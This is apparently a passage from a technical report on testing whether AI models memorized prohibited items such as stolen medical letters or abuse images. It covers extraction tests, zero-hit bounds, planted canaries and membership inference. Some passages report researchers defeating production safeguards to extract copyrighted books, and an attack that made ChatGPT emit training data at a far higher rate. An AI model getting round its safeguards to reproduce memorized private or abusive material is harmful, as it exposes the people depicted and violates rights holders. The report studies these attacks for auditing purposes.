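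Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce about 4% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* before it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When they started again from the opening of each chapter and repeated some of the refused requests, they recovered more of the book. The model was the same in both tests, so someone who had stopped after the first would have underestimated how much it had memorized.

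### Starting from the item or sampling freely

The most sensitive tests start from the item itself, giving a language model the text's prefix or an image generator the image's caption. A developer doesn't have the prohibited item, so a custodian would have to run such a test on the developer's weights. For text, the custodian could calculate how likely the model is to reproduce the item, without generating anything. For images, it would have to generate pictures, perhaps without knowing the photograph's caption in the training data.

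The alternative is free sampling, in which the tester generates many outputs from ordinary prompts and a custodian checks their hashes against its list. The developer doesn't need the item for this, but if the item is an abuse image, an authorized tester would have to generate the outputs.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used free sampling to recover gigabytes of training data from open models such as Pythia and GPT-Neo, as an attacker could without knowing the data. But such a search finds whatever the model reproduces most readily, which may not include the item the developer is worried about.

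For images, the methods are less developed. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) list it as an open problem whether a specific image can be recovered from a model's weights. (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery.) They note that current extraction methods need either known prompts or substantial knowledge of the training data. They also cite an earlier study that found only 109 near-copies among 350,000 of the most duplicated training images, and infer that recoverable memorization is uncommon. That may be right, but 109 is a lower bound because it counts only the copies that one method found.

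### What no hits in n attempts can prove

Failures do give an upper bound on something narrower, the rate at which a particular procedure produces copies. Suppose each output has the same chance r of being a copy and the outputs are independent. The chance that n outputs include no copies is then (1 − r)ⁿ, as with repeated attempts from a prefix. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%. If r were any higher, a run without a single hit would be less likely than one in twenty. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for r gives

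r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 outputs with no hits, the exact limit is 2.95%, and after a million it is about three in a million.

This holds only if the outputs are independent. Running one prompt a thousand times with greedy decoding, for example, counts as a single trial. The formula also assumes that the custodian recognises every copy. If its hashes match only 80% of them, the limit after a million outputs rises from 3 to 3.75 per million.

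More importantly, r is an average over all the prompts the tester might have used, weighted by how often each one comes up. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes the model return a certain photograph half the time. The average rate is then one in two billion, and a million outputs have only a 0.05% chance of including the photograph. The tester would correctly report a rate below three in a million, but anyone who knew the prompt would need about two attempts to extract the photograph. The bound applies only to the tester's sampling procedure, and a different procedure could have a far higher rate.

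Even in ordinary use, a very low limit on the rate of copying may still allow too many copies. If a service generates 100 million pictures a month, a rate of three per million would mean 300 copies a month. To show with 95% confidence that a model should produce no more than one copy over its lifetime, a tester would have to generate about three times as many outputs as users ever will without finding a copy, and nobody knows how many outputs users will generate if the weights are public.

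### An item that appears once in a million attempts

Consider a stolen medical letter that a model reproduces once per million attempts when given the letter's prefix. A custodian who makes 100,000 attempts has a 9.5% chance of seeing it, so more than nine such tests in ten would find nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the custodian needs

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million attempts

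Without the prefix, the model has to write the opening of the letter itself before it can continue. Suppose it does this once in a trillion outputs. That is generous for a 50-token opening, because it requires an average probability of about 0.58 for each correct token. The whole letter would then appear once in 10¹⁸ outputs, and a tester generating a thousand outputs per second would need about 95 million years for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even if the model had memorized the letter well enough to complete it from the prefix every time, sampling without the prefix would still take about 95 years to give the same chance.

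Free sampling can't show that a model has not memorized a particular rare text. It can show that users are unlikely to come across the text by accident, but someone who already has part of it may still be able to extract the rest.

### How much the result depends on the method

Sampling can extract several times as much as greedy decoding from the same model with the same prefixes. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the training data of the Pythia models. Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of them with greedy decoding and 9.04% with top-k sampling and enough attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Measured in percentage points, the greedy test missed more in the larger model.

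With few attempts, however, greedy decoding can overstate what a user would see. If an email counts as extractable only when n sampled attempts have at least an even chance of producing it, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 attempts per email to match its greedy rate. The two methods can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling for any number of attempts. A developer who used the greedy test to choose between them would have picked GPT-Neo, the model more likely to leak these emails under sampling.

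Changing the prompt can affect the result even more. In 2023, ChatGPT rarely reproduced training data in ordinary conversation. The standard test, in which a model is given the first half of a passage to continue, revealed little because a chatbot tends to reply to the passage instead. Nasr and colleagues found an attack that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and emit training data at 150 times its usual rate. They concluded that current alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developer intends, do not eliminate memorization.

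The zero-hit formula can't rule out such a surprise. If a tester had seen no training data in 1,000 ordinary conversations, the upper limit on the rate would have been 0.3%, and a rate 150 times higher would be 45%. The limit would still have been valid for ordinary conversation, but almost useless as a guide to what the weights contained.

### Books in open models

Books make good test cases because researchers can compare a model's output with the full text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. They cut each book into overlapping 100-token passages, about 27,000 of them for *The Great Gatsby*, and calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the second half of each passage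 when given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books by this standard. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. It could produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book given only the first few words. An average over all 200 books would not have revealed these exceptions.

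Developers often report the share of randomly chosen training passages that a model reproduces. Cooper and colleagues object that a copyright claim concerns a specific work, so an average rate can't settle it. An average rate also can't show whether a model has memorized a specific prohibited item. Lemley and Cooper warn against broad statements about what AI models memorize, because it varies so much.

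Extraction can also be easier than a probability near the 0.1% threshold implies. Cooper and colleagues mention later work in which a deterministic decoding method often recovered near-verbatim versions of passages close to that threshold. Random sampling would take about a thousand attempts to produce the exact passage, but this method produced a close copy on the first try. A tester's estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs may therefore prove too high if someone later finds a better extraction method.

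### Books in production models

Ahmed and colleagues asked whether the same thing could happen with commercial products, which have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. They tested four models between mid-August and mid-September 2025 and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered from each model in a single run.

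| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.40 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.40 |

Ahmed and colleagues had to defeat safeguards to get Claude and GPT-4.1 to start reproducing memorized text, but didn't need to with Gemini or Grok. GPT-4.1 took far more attempts than Claude. They warn against using these results to rank the models, because they used different settings for each. When they tried nine combinations of settings on Gemini, the amount of Harry Potter they recovered varied considerably.

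Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude was again the main exception. They recovered at least 94% of each of four books from it, including *1984*. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that they recovered from Grok came to about 3,700 words, enough for several medical letters.

The failures are more relevant to a developer making a negative claim. None of the four models continued the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel in Books3, or of *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models may well have trained on the older book and almost certainly had not trained on the newer one, but the test gave the same result for both.

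These results show that a refusal is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a text. A developer testing its own model should therefore test the weights directly, without the product's filters, and preferably before any training that teaches the model to refuse. The results don't show that a rare prohibited item is likely to come out. The first Harry Potter book is among the most widely copied and quoted texts on the web, and the experiments on repetition showed that an item with one or two copies is much harder to extract.

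### How much should a failure count?

A failure should lower a developer's estimate that the model has memorized an item, but by how much depends on the test's sensitivity, s, which is the share of memorized items of that kind that the test would find. If the developer's estimate was P before the test, then after a failure it should be

P(1 − s) / (1 − Ps)

Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the model has memorized a text at 10%. If the extraction test finds 99% of memorized texts, a failed attempt lowers that estimate to about 0.1%. If the test finds half of them, the estimate falls to 5.3%, and if it finds one in twenty, to 9.5%. Free sampling has almost no chance of finding a single rare text even if the model has memorized it, so a failure barely changes the estimate, however much computing time the developer used.

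The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a test was. A million attempts with ordinary prompts may be less informative than a single calculation that starts from the item's prefix. To measure s, the developer needs items that the model is known to have memorized, and running more tests on the prohibited item is no substitute for them.

### Detecting specialized models

Researchers have also developed tests that don't depend on a model producing a copy. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Gaussian probing, which detects image generators that someone has adapted to make abuse imagery. Offenders often make these adaptations as LoRA adaptors, which are small, easily shared add-on files that change how a general model behaves.

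The test feeds random noise into a model with the adaptor attached and records the activity in the model's internal layers as the model removes the noise. It averages these recordings over many random inputs and gives the result to a classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish harmful adaptors from harmless ones. The test needs no prompt and never produces a picture. The researchers didn't possess or generate any CSAM, and had access to the harmful adaptors only through authorized organisations.

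The classifier identified every abuse-specialized adaptor in the study. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless adaptors for two of the three image generators, and 4.2% for the third, FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged a few adaptors specialized for adult pornography, though Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of these may have been trained on abuse material.

WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release about the work, reports 100% accuracy in identifying these adaptors. But the samples for the three generators contained only 18, 34 and 74 adaptors. Applied to missed detections, the zero-hit formula gives 95% upper limits of 15%, 8% and 4% on the miss rate, assuming that future adaptors resemble those in the study. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the classes can be separated in their data,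 and say explicitly that they don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

Gaussian probing is useful to websites that host models, which may receive thousands of new adaptors a month, but it doesn't test for copies. A general image generator whose billions of training images included a few abuse images has not specialized in them, even if it memorized one. Mai and colleagues note that such methods detect harmful categories and that detecting specialization in a specific person is harder. Detecting a single photograph is harder still, so the developer in the opening example would learn almost nothing about memorization from a clean result.

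### Memorized but never generated

*From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, September 2026) presents a test that looks for individual images and found signs of memorization that sampling had missed. The test has a diffusion model denoise a clean picture as if it contained a certain amount of noise, then feeds the result back in and repeats. If the picture has been memorized, the model keeps returning it almost unchanged. Otherwise the picture gradually blurs or turns into something more typical.

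They call the highest noise level at which the picture survives its critical scale. A picture x survives at a given level if every output xₖ over K rounds satisfies

‖xₖ − x‖ ≤ r‖x‖

which means that it never moves further from the original than a fixed fraction r of the original's size, measured over all its pixel values.

The theory behind the test explains why a model might memorize a picture but hardly ever generate it. For an idealised model, take a picture that makes up a small share θ of the training data and whose only neighbour is at distance d. Its critical scale is roughly

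d / √(2 log(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale, while doubling the number of copies raises it by only a few percent. But the chance of generating a picture depends mainly on how many copies there were. So an unusual picture with a single copy can have a high critical scale and still almost never appear in samples.

López Amado and colleagues tested the effect of duplication on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. They trained a model on the full training set plus extra copies of 64 pictures, repeating each between 2 and 800 times. About a third of the model's outputs were copies of these pictures. The pictures with at least eight copies had typical critical scales of 1.04 to 1.43, compared with 0.14 for pictures that occurred once. In a model trained without the extra copies, the same 64 pictures scored between 0.12 and 0.27, so the repetition caused the difference.

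The experiment on rare pictures used two models trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus added pictures from four sources, some much less like the rest than others. Each added picture went into the training set of only one model, in 1 to 32 copies. The extraction test consisted of generating 100,000 images from each model and looking for near-copies. For comparison, a second test flagged a picture if its critical scale was higher than that of 95% of similar pictures that neither model had seen, so its false alarm rate was about 5%.

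| Source of the added pictures | Copies needed for sampling to find them | Copies needed for critical scale to flag them | Share of never-generated pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 images | about 8 | 8 | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100, different kinds of object | about 8 | 8 | 22.0% |
| Photographed house numbers | about 8 | 4 | 48.6% |
| Coloured handwritten digits | about 8 | 1 | 88.2% |

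Among the coloured digits, the most unusual pictures, the test flagged 8 of the 12 that had only one copy, and sampling found none of them. A tester relying on the 100,000 samples could have correctly said that the model produced any one of these pictures less than about three times per 100,000 outputs, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model had not memorized them.

The same gap appeared when the researchers varied the size of the training set. With 2,000 training images, only 4 of 50,000 outputs were copies, but a randomly chosen training image still had about a 90% chance of having a higher critical scale than an unseen one. With 10,000 or more images, they found no copies, and the critical scales of training images matched those of unseen images.

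A picture can survive this test without being extractable, because the test starts from the complete picture. A picture that never appears in samples might satisfy the weaker reading of "no reproducible copy", under which no realistic effort would bring it out. But someone who has part of a picture may be able to recover the rest, a risk that free sampling would not reveal. When López Amado and colleagues hid one quarter of some images that Stable Diffusion was known to have memorized, the model could in some cases restore the hidden part accurately without a caption.

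The evidence for large models is weaker. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best version of the test separated 94 fully or partly memorized images from ordinary training images almost perfectly, but so did an existing method. Researchers had found all 94 by generating copies, so this experiment can't show whether the test would detect an image that a large model never generates. In the experiment on rare pictures, the value of r that the researchers had selected in advance failed, and they then chose another, although a wide range of values gave results similar to those from the new one.

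A low critical scale doesn't show that a model has not memorized prohibited material either. In the duplication experiment, the test could barely distinguish pictures that appeared once in the training data from pictures that weren't in it. The model may have retained hardly any trace of the single-copy pictures, or the test may not be sensitive enough to detect the traces.

The developer also can't run this test on a prohibited image, because the test requires the image itself and similar unseen images to set the threshold. A custodian that holds both could run it on the developer's weights. But each round produces a picture, and if the model has memorized the image, that picture would be a close copy. The custodian would therefore need legal permission to make such images as well as to hold them.

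## Can harmless stand-ins replace the prohibited items?

A developer that is not allowed to hold prohibited items can plant canaries, harmless items of its own, in the training data and test whether the model memorizes them. Because the developer made the canaries, it can lawfully keep them, prompt the model with them and compare the outputs with the originals. If the model reproduces none of a large number of canaries, it probably also reproduces few prohibited items. This inference holds only if the model memorizes both about equally easily, which is hard to check.

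### Planting and testing canaries

The developer first creates canaries that resemble the prohibited class in length, format and rarity. Invented hospital letters could stand in for stolen ones. For abuse images, the developer could use lawful, unpublished photographs of something equally rare in the data, with captions of a similar kind. The developer doesn't need to see a prohibited item, because a custodian can describe the class in general terms, such as how many copies of an image usually circulate. For text, knowing the basic format may be enough. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write unusual emails at a high temperature, using a prompt that drew on the basic format of the private emails but not on their contents.

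The developer then decides how many copies of each canary to use, holds back a random half of the canaries as controls, and inserts copies of the rest at random points in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing this in the training run that produces the final model, so that the test measures the model people will use.

After training, the developer tries to extract each canary with as much help as any attacker could have. Mitchell and colleagues gave their model the first 50 tokens of each email and checked whether it produced the next 10, allowing for a few errors. They used 3,000 planted emails and 3,000 controls, and subtracted the controls the model completed by guesswork. For images, the tester can supply the caption or part of the picture. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 small pictures and had a diffusion model fill in each one 5,000 times. The best attempts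 were much closer to the original when the picture had been in the training data.

It also makes sense to repeat some canaries hundreds of times, so that the model almost certainly memorizes them. If the test can't extract even those, its failure to extract the others is little evidence that the model hasn't memorized them.

### The exposure score

An extraction test records only whether the model outputs a canary. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced a more sensitive score called exposure. They planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. They ranked all one billion versions of the sentence, each with a different nine-digit number, by the probability the model assigned them. The planted number ranked first. The second-ranked number differed from it by one digit and was about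 15 times less likely.

Exposure is

log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary that ranks first among a billion candidate numbers has an exposure of 29.9, the maximum. If 999 other numbers had ranked higher, its exposure would have been 19.9. A canary that had no effect on the model would be equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure would be below 1 about half the time. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses that an attacker working down the list would need.

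A canary can have the maximum exposure even if the model doesn't readily output it. In this experiment, the model's most likely next character after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number begins with 2. Exposure can therefore detect memorization that an extraction attempt misses. If the planted canaries rank no higher than chance, that is stronger evidence that the model hasn't memorized them than a failed extraction would be.

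Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on millions of users' messages. Very rare canaries left no sign of memorization. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, meaning it outranked all but about one in a thousand alternatives. But the model had only millions of parameters, far fewer than current models have.

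Nasr and colleagues planted images of random noise in a diffusion model's training data. Some images reached the test's maximum exposure score of 10 after only two insertions, but more copies did not always raise the score. The researchers warn that random noise may not be the most effective canary.

### From 1,000 canaries to 40 prohibited items

Suppose a developer plants 1,000 canaries and can't extract any. By the same formula as for failed extraction attempts, the 95% upper limit on the share of such items that the model would reproduce is about 0.3%. If 40 prohibited items remained in the data, and each had at most a 0.3% chance of being extractable, the chance that at least one is extractable would be at most

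1 − (1 − 0.003)⁴⁰ ≈ 11%

This assumes that the 40 chances are independent, but that assumption matters little. Without it, the limit is 40 × 0.3%, or 12%.

The number of remaining items matters more. With 250 items, the same experiment gives a limit of 53%. To bring the limit below 1%, the developer would need about 12,000 canaries for 40 items and about 75,000 for 250. Adding 75,000 canaries to five billion images would be a tiny change, but testing each canary takes time.

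How closely the canaries resemble the prohibited items matters most. The canary experiment would give the same results even if prohibited items were ten times as likely to be extractable as the canaries. But the upper limit on the chance that a given item is extractable would then be 3%, and the limit on the chance that at least one of the 40 is extractable would rise from 11% to about 70%.

### Why ordinary canaries understate leakage

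Developers have planted canaries in the training data of large language models and concluded that the models memorize little, yet outside researchers have extracted plenty of training data from such models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the discrepancy to the choice of examples. Extraction finds whatever a model has memorized best, but developers usually plant strings of random tokens, which may not be especially easy to memorize.

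They built stronger canaries by taking an ordinary passage and adding a secret, usually a single token, that the model would not expect there. They chose the secret in several ways:

- a token that is very rare in the training data;
- a pair of tokens that rarely occur together;
- the token that the model itself considers least likely to come next;
- a new token added to the model's vocabulary and used only in canaries.

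Panda and colleagues planted some of the canaries and tried to tell them from the rest by how well the model predicted them. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, they identified 49.6% of the planted canaries when using the stronger type, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With random canaries, they identified only 4.2%. A developer using random canaries would therefore have seen less than a tenth of the leakage that the stronger ones revealed.

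However, this test measures whether a canary left a trace, and Panda and colleagues did not try to extract the canaries. A new token is easy to detect partly because it appears nowhere else in the training data. This makes it good for detecting leakage, but it has little in common with a hospital letter or a photograph.

### Audits that need one training run

Canaries can also test a claim of differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change the trained model. The limit is a number, ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Earlier audits needed hundreds of training runs, some with a particular example and some without it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that uses many canaries in a single run instead.

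The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries went in, and can skip the uncertain ones. If the promised ε holds, the chance of guessing any one coin flip correctly is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

ignoring a small correction. For ε = 1, this is 73%. If the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right, the true ε is, with 95% confidence, at least about 0.96.

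Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier with a promised ε of at most 4 and, with access to every step of training, showed that the true value was at least 1.8. Panda and colleagues had only the finished language model's output probabilities. For the same promised limit, their new-token canaries gave an average lower bound of 0.97, compared with 0.09 for random canaries.

Later work has changed both the guessing and the canaries. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant that gives better estimates, in which the auditor guesses which one of K canaries went into the training data. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses optimization to design image canaries on a small classifier, and these also outperform standard ones on larger classifiers. However, *UniAud* (2025) reports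 that one-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows, partly because the canaries are not truly independent.

These audits give a lower bound on leakage, so they can disprove a privacy guarantee but can't show that leakage is small. In one of the tests by Panda and colleagues, the model was trained on each canary about once and the audit returned a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with any true ε up to the promised limit of 4. A developer in this position can borrow the practice of including canaries at random, because the canaries left out provide the matched controls that the developer can't obtain for the prohibited items.

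### Are canaries and prohibited items alike?

Prohibited items are probably unusual compared with the rest of the data, and an average can hide how exposed unusual items are. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. They measured how often an attacker could detect that a picture had been in the training data while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the pictures that had not. The average detection rate was about 4%, but the rate for the most vulnerable picture was 99.9%. Mislabelled, ambiguous and odd pictures, such as a boat on land, were especially vulnerable. A developer who used 500 randomly chosen pictures as canaries would have found a rate near 4%, which does not show how exposed the most vulnerable pictures are.

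Unusual text doesn't necessarily make a good canary either, as Huang and colleagues found with shuffled text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used both repeated stories and random strings, and notes that the random strings may be less representative of the documents language models memorize.

A canary can also fail if the model can work out its secret from the rest of the example. In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples whose answers contained a four-digit code. When the question also contained the code, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy it from there. Even after 64 copies of each canary, the median exposure was below 1.2 when the researchers hid the code from the question at test time. When they also hid it from the question during training, the median reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 copies.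 A developer who planted letters with the patient's name in both the question and the answer could therefore wrongly conclude that the model memorizes almost nothing from letters where the name appears only in the answer.

The number of copies is easier to control. The developer can plant groups of canaries with 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies, including cropped or reworded ones, and limit its claim to items with no more copies than the highest count at which the canaries stayed hidden. But canaries affect one another. In a model that handles both images and text, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the median exposure of canaries with one copy rose from 4.11 to 6.99 when they added others with 8 and 16 copies. This error is on the safe side when the developer claims that a model has not memorized something, because it makes the canaries look easier to memorize than they would be alone. Canaries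 can also make one another look harder to memorize. Aerni and colleagues point out that if many canaries are pictures of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land, and no single picture is unusual any more. A thousand invented letters written from one template could have the same problem.

The effect of position in training depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted canaries, eight copies of each, in different parts of GPT-OSS-20B's fine-tuning. The table shows the canaries' median exposure.

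| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling towards the end | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a falling learning rate, a developer who planted every canary near the end would have found almost no memorization, even though an item seen earlier could have left a strong trace. Spreading the canaries evenly through training avoids this. If the developer later learns when the model trained on a contaminated file, it can restrict the test to canaries from that part of training, but this leaves fewer of them. If 100 of the 1,000 canaries fall in the right tenth of training and none is extractable, the upper limit on the chance that any given item is extractable is about 3%. The upper limit on the chance that at least one of 40 items is extractable is again about 70%.

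The evidence is most limited for image generators. Panda and colleagues tested language models, and Schwarzschild and colleagues used pictures as inputs to models that produce text. Nasr and colleagues showed with planted noise images that canaries can work in an image generator, but noise is very unlike a photograph. They also found that some real pictures are inherently easier to memorize. A diffusion model and a different kind of image generator had memorized 244 of the same pictures, when about 10 would be expected by chance. The researchers couldn't explain what makes these pictures easier to memorize, so a developer can't be sure that its canaries share that property.

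A custodian could partly check whether the canaries resemble the prohibited images by measuring how far each set lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data and reporting only the distances. A large difference between the two sets would be a reason to reject the canaries. Similar distances would be encouraging, but they wouldn't prove that the model memorizes both kinds of image equally well. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that their results, which come from invented codes, don't directly calibrate the risk for real private records.

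### Making the canaries easier to memorize

A developer could reply that the canaries don't have to match the prohibited items as long as they are easier to memorize than any plausible prohibited item. If the model reproduces none of the easier items, it should not reproduce the harder ones. This is the best argument for the method, and some evidence suggests that developers can make such canaries. When Aerni and colleagues used randomly mislabelled pictures as canaries, the attack succeeded about as often as it did on the most vulnerable picture in CIFAR-10. Its success rate on the 500 most vulnerable real pictures as a group was only 63%.

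That evidence concerns detecting whether an item was in the training data, and the canaries that are easiest to detect may not be the easiest to extract. Mitchell and colleagues found that the most random-looking canaries were not the best for either purpose, and that the best canaries for extraction were closer to natural text than the best ones for detection. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that canaries far from the ordinary data have limited influence on what a model writes in response to ordinary prompts. A mislabelled picture has no obvious equivalent for an image generator that trains without labels. Aerni and colleagues describe how to choose strong canaries systematically as an open problem.

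Adding copies of the canaries is a simpler way to build in a margin. In the fine-tuning experiments by Noor and colleagues, doubling the copies made extraction about eight times as likely while extraction was still rare. If that held for the developer's model, canaries with twice as many copies as any prohibited item would allow for prohibited items up to eight times as easy to extract. Four times as many copies would allow for a factor of 64. The developer would still need an upper limit on the number of copies of any prohibited item, and would have to measure the effect of extra copies on its own model.

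The developer could also test the argument on lawful material. It would plant examples of, say, 20 varied kinds of document or photograph and check whether the canaries are easier to extract than every one of them. If the prohibited class were like a random draw from the same range of material, the chance that it would be easier to memorize than all 20 kinds would be one in 21, or about 5%. Abuse images are not a random draw, but if even one of the 20 kinds proved as easy to extract as the canaries, that would refute the claim that the canaries are easier to extract than any plausible item.

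The canaries can be too easy to memorize. If the model reproduces some of them, the developer can't tell whether it would also reproduce the prohibited items, and so can't use the experiment to clear the model.

### Planning before training

The developer has to plant canaries before or during training, usually before it knows whether the data contains anything prohibited. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) plants canaries because nobody knows in advance which private details an imperfect filter has left behind. A developer that trains on web data could plant them routinely throughout training, repeating some more often than others. The canaries seem to do little harm to the model. Accuracy fell by less than 5% for Steinke and colleagues, and canaries made up only 0.0027% of the data in one of the tests by Panda and colleagues.

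One option for a developer that planted no canaries is to test with random strings that already occur in web text, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses (Rossi et al., 2025, *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*). These strings can serve as canaries because anyone can generate more in the same format to use as controls. They are useful for language models, but they resemble a leaked password more than a medical letter, and photographs have no obvious equivalent.

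*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits a finished model by comparing examples that were in its training data with examples that were not. It likens planting canaries at random to a randomized medical trial, and its own method to an observational study. The method has to correct for other differences between the two groups, so its conclusions depend on how well that correction works.

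The developer could also retrain the model with canaries added to the same data, keeping the same settings. This would give direct evidence about the new model and fairly good evidence about the old one, but it would cost as much as the original training. The developer also can't lawfully or decently train on the prohibited items again now that it knows about them. It could remove them first, and the canaries could still show how readily a model trained this way memorizes rare items. Fine-tuning the existing model on canaries is much cheaper, but it measures only what the model memorizes during fine-tuning.

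## Can membership inference show that an item was absent?

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data, and it works on a finished model. Canaries don't show this for a particular prohibited item, only how a model treats a developer's own stand-ins. Proof that an item was absent would also show that the model had not memorized it. But existing tests are much better at showing that a model trained on an item than that it did not, and they do worst with items that appeared only once or twice.

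### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, averaged over the tokens if the example is a text. The simplest test classifies an item as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. The test's true positive rate is the share of members that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces both rates.

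Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed that a single threshold can perform badly. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and applied the loss test to the whole collection. The test was right about 60% of the time, but only 48% of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss were members. Some pictures are so easy that a model gets them right whether or not it trained on them.

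Their own test, the likelihood ratio attack, allows for this by asking what to expect for each example separately. The tester trains many "shadow models" similar to the target, half of them with the example in their data and half without. For each one, the tester takes the model's confidence p in the right answer and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which follows a bell curve fairly closely. The tester then fits one curve to each group and computes

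Λ = (likelihood of the target's value if it trained on the example) / (likelihood if it did not)

A large Λ suggests membership. With 256 shadow models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, this attack identified 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories. It identified 1.4% of the members for a small language model that had gone through its data 20 times. The plain loss threshold identified at most 0.1% in each case.

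Every version of the test requires the item itself, so only a custodian could run it on a prohibited one. The full version also requires training half the shadow models on the item, which for an abuse image would mean deliberately making dozens of models that might memorize it. Carlini and colleagues also describe a version that uses only shadow models trained without the item and tests whether the target is unusually confident for such a model. It is nearly as accurate, but each shadow model should resemble the target, so if the target is large, training even one would cost about as much as training the target did.

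A membership test could add less for text than for images, because a custodian who has a text and the model's weights can directly calculate the chance that the model will reproduce it. That is closer to what the developer wants to know than whether the text was in the training data.

### What a negative result is worth

Researchers usually set the threshold so that false positives are rare, because they want to be sure of the members they identify. Suppose a test catches 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and that a search of the data has left a 1% chance that the item was in it. After a negative result, the chance is

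(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.95%

The negative result barely changes the chance that the item was in the training data, because 95% of members and 99.9% of non-members test negative. A positive result would have raised that chance from 1% to about 34%.

A custodian trying to clear an item could instead choose a threshold that catches nearly all members and accept many false alarms. To cut the chance that the item was a member from 1% to 0.1%, a negative result has to be about ten times as common among non-members as among members. A test that missed 5% of members would therefore have to clear about half of the non-members.

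Membership inference can show that an item was absent from the training data of some models. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members, and Carlini and colleagues describe the loss test as a strong test of non-membership. But that classifier had learned to label all its training pictures correctly, so a picture it got badly wrong was unlikely to be one of them. A language model that goes through its data about once still predicts many of its training texts poorly. A high loss on a stolen letter would therefore be weak evidence that the letter was absent from the data, although it would suggest that the model can't recite it.

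### Why tests on language models looked better than they were

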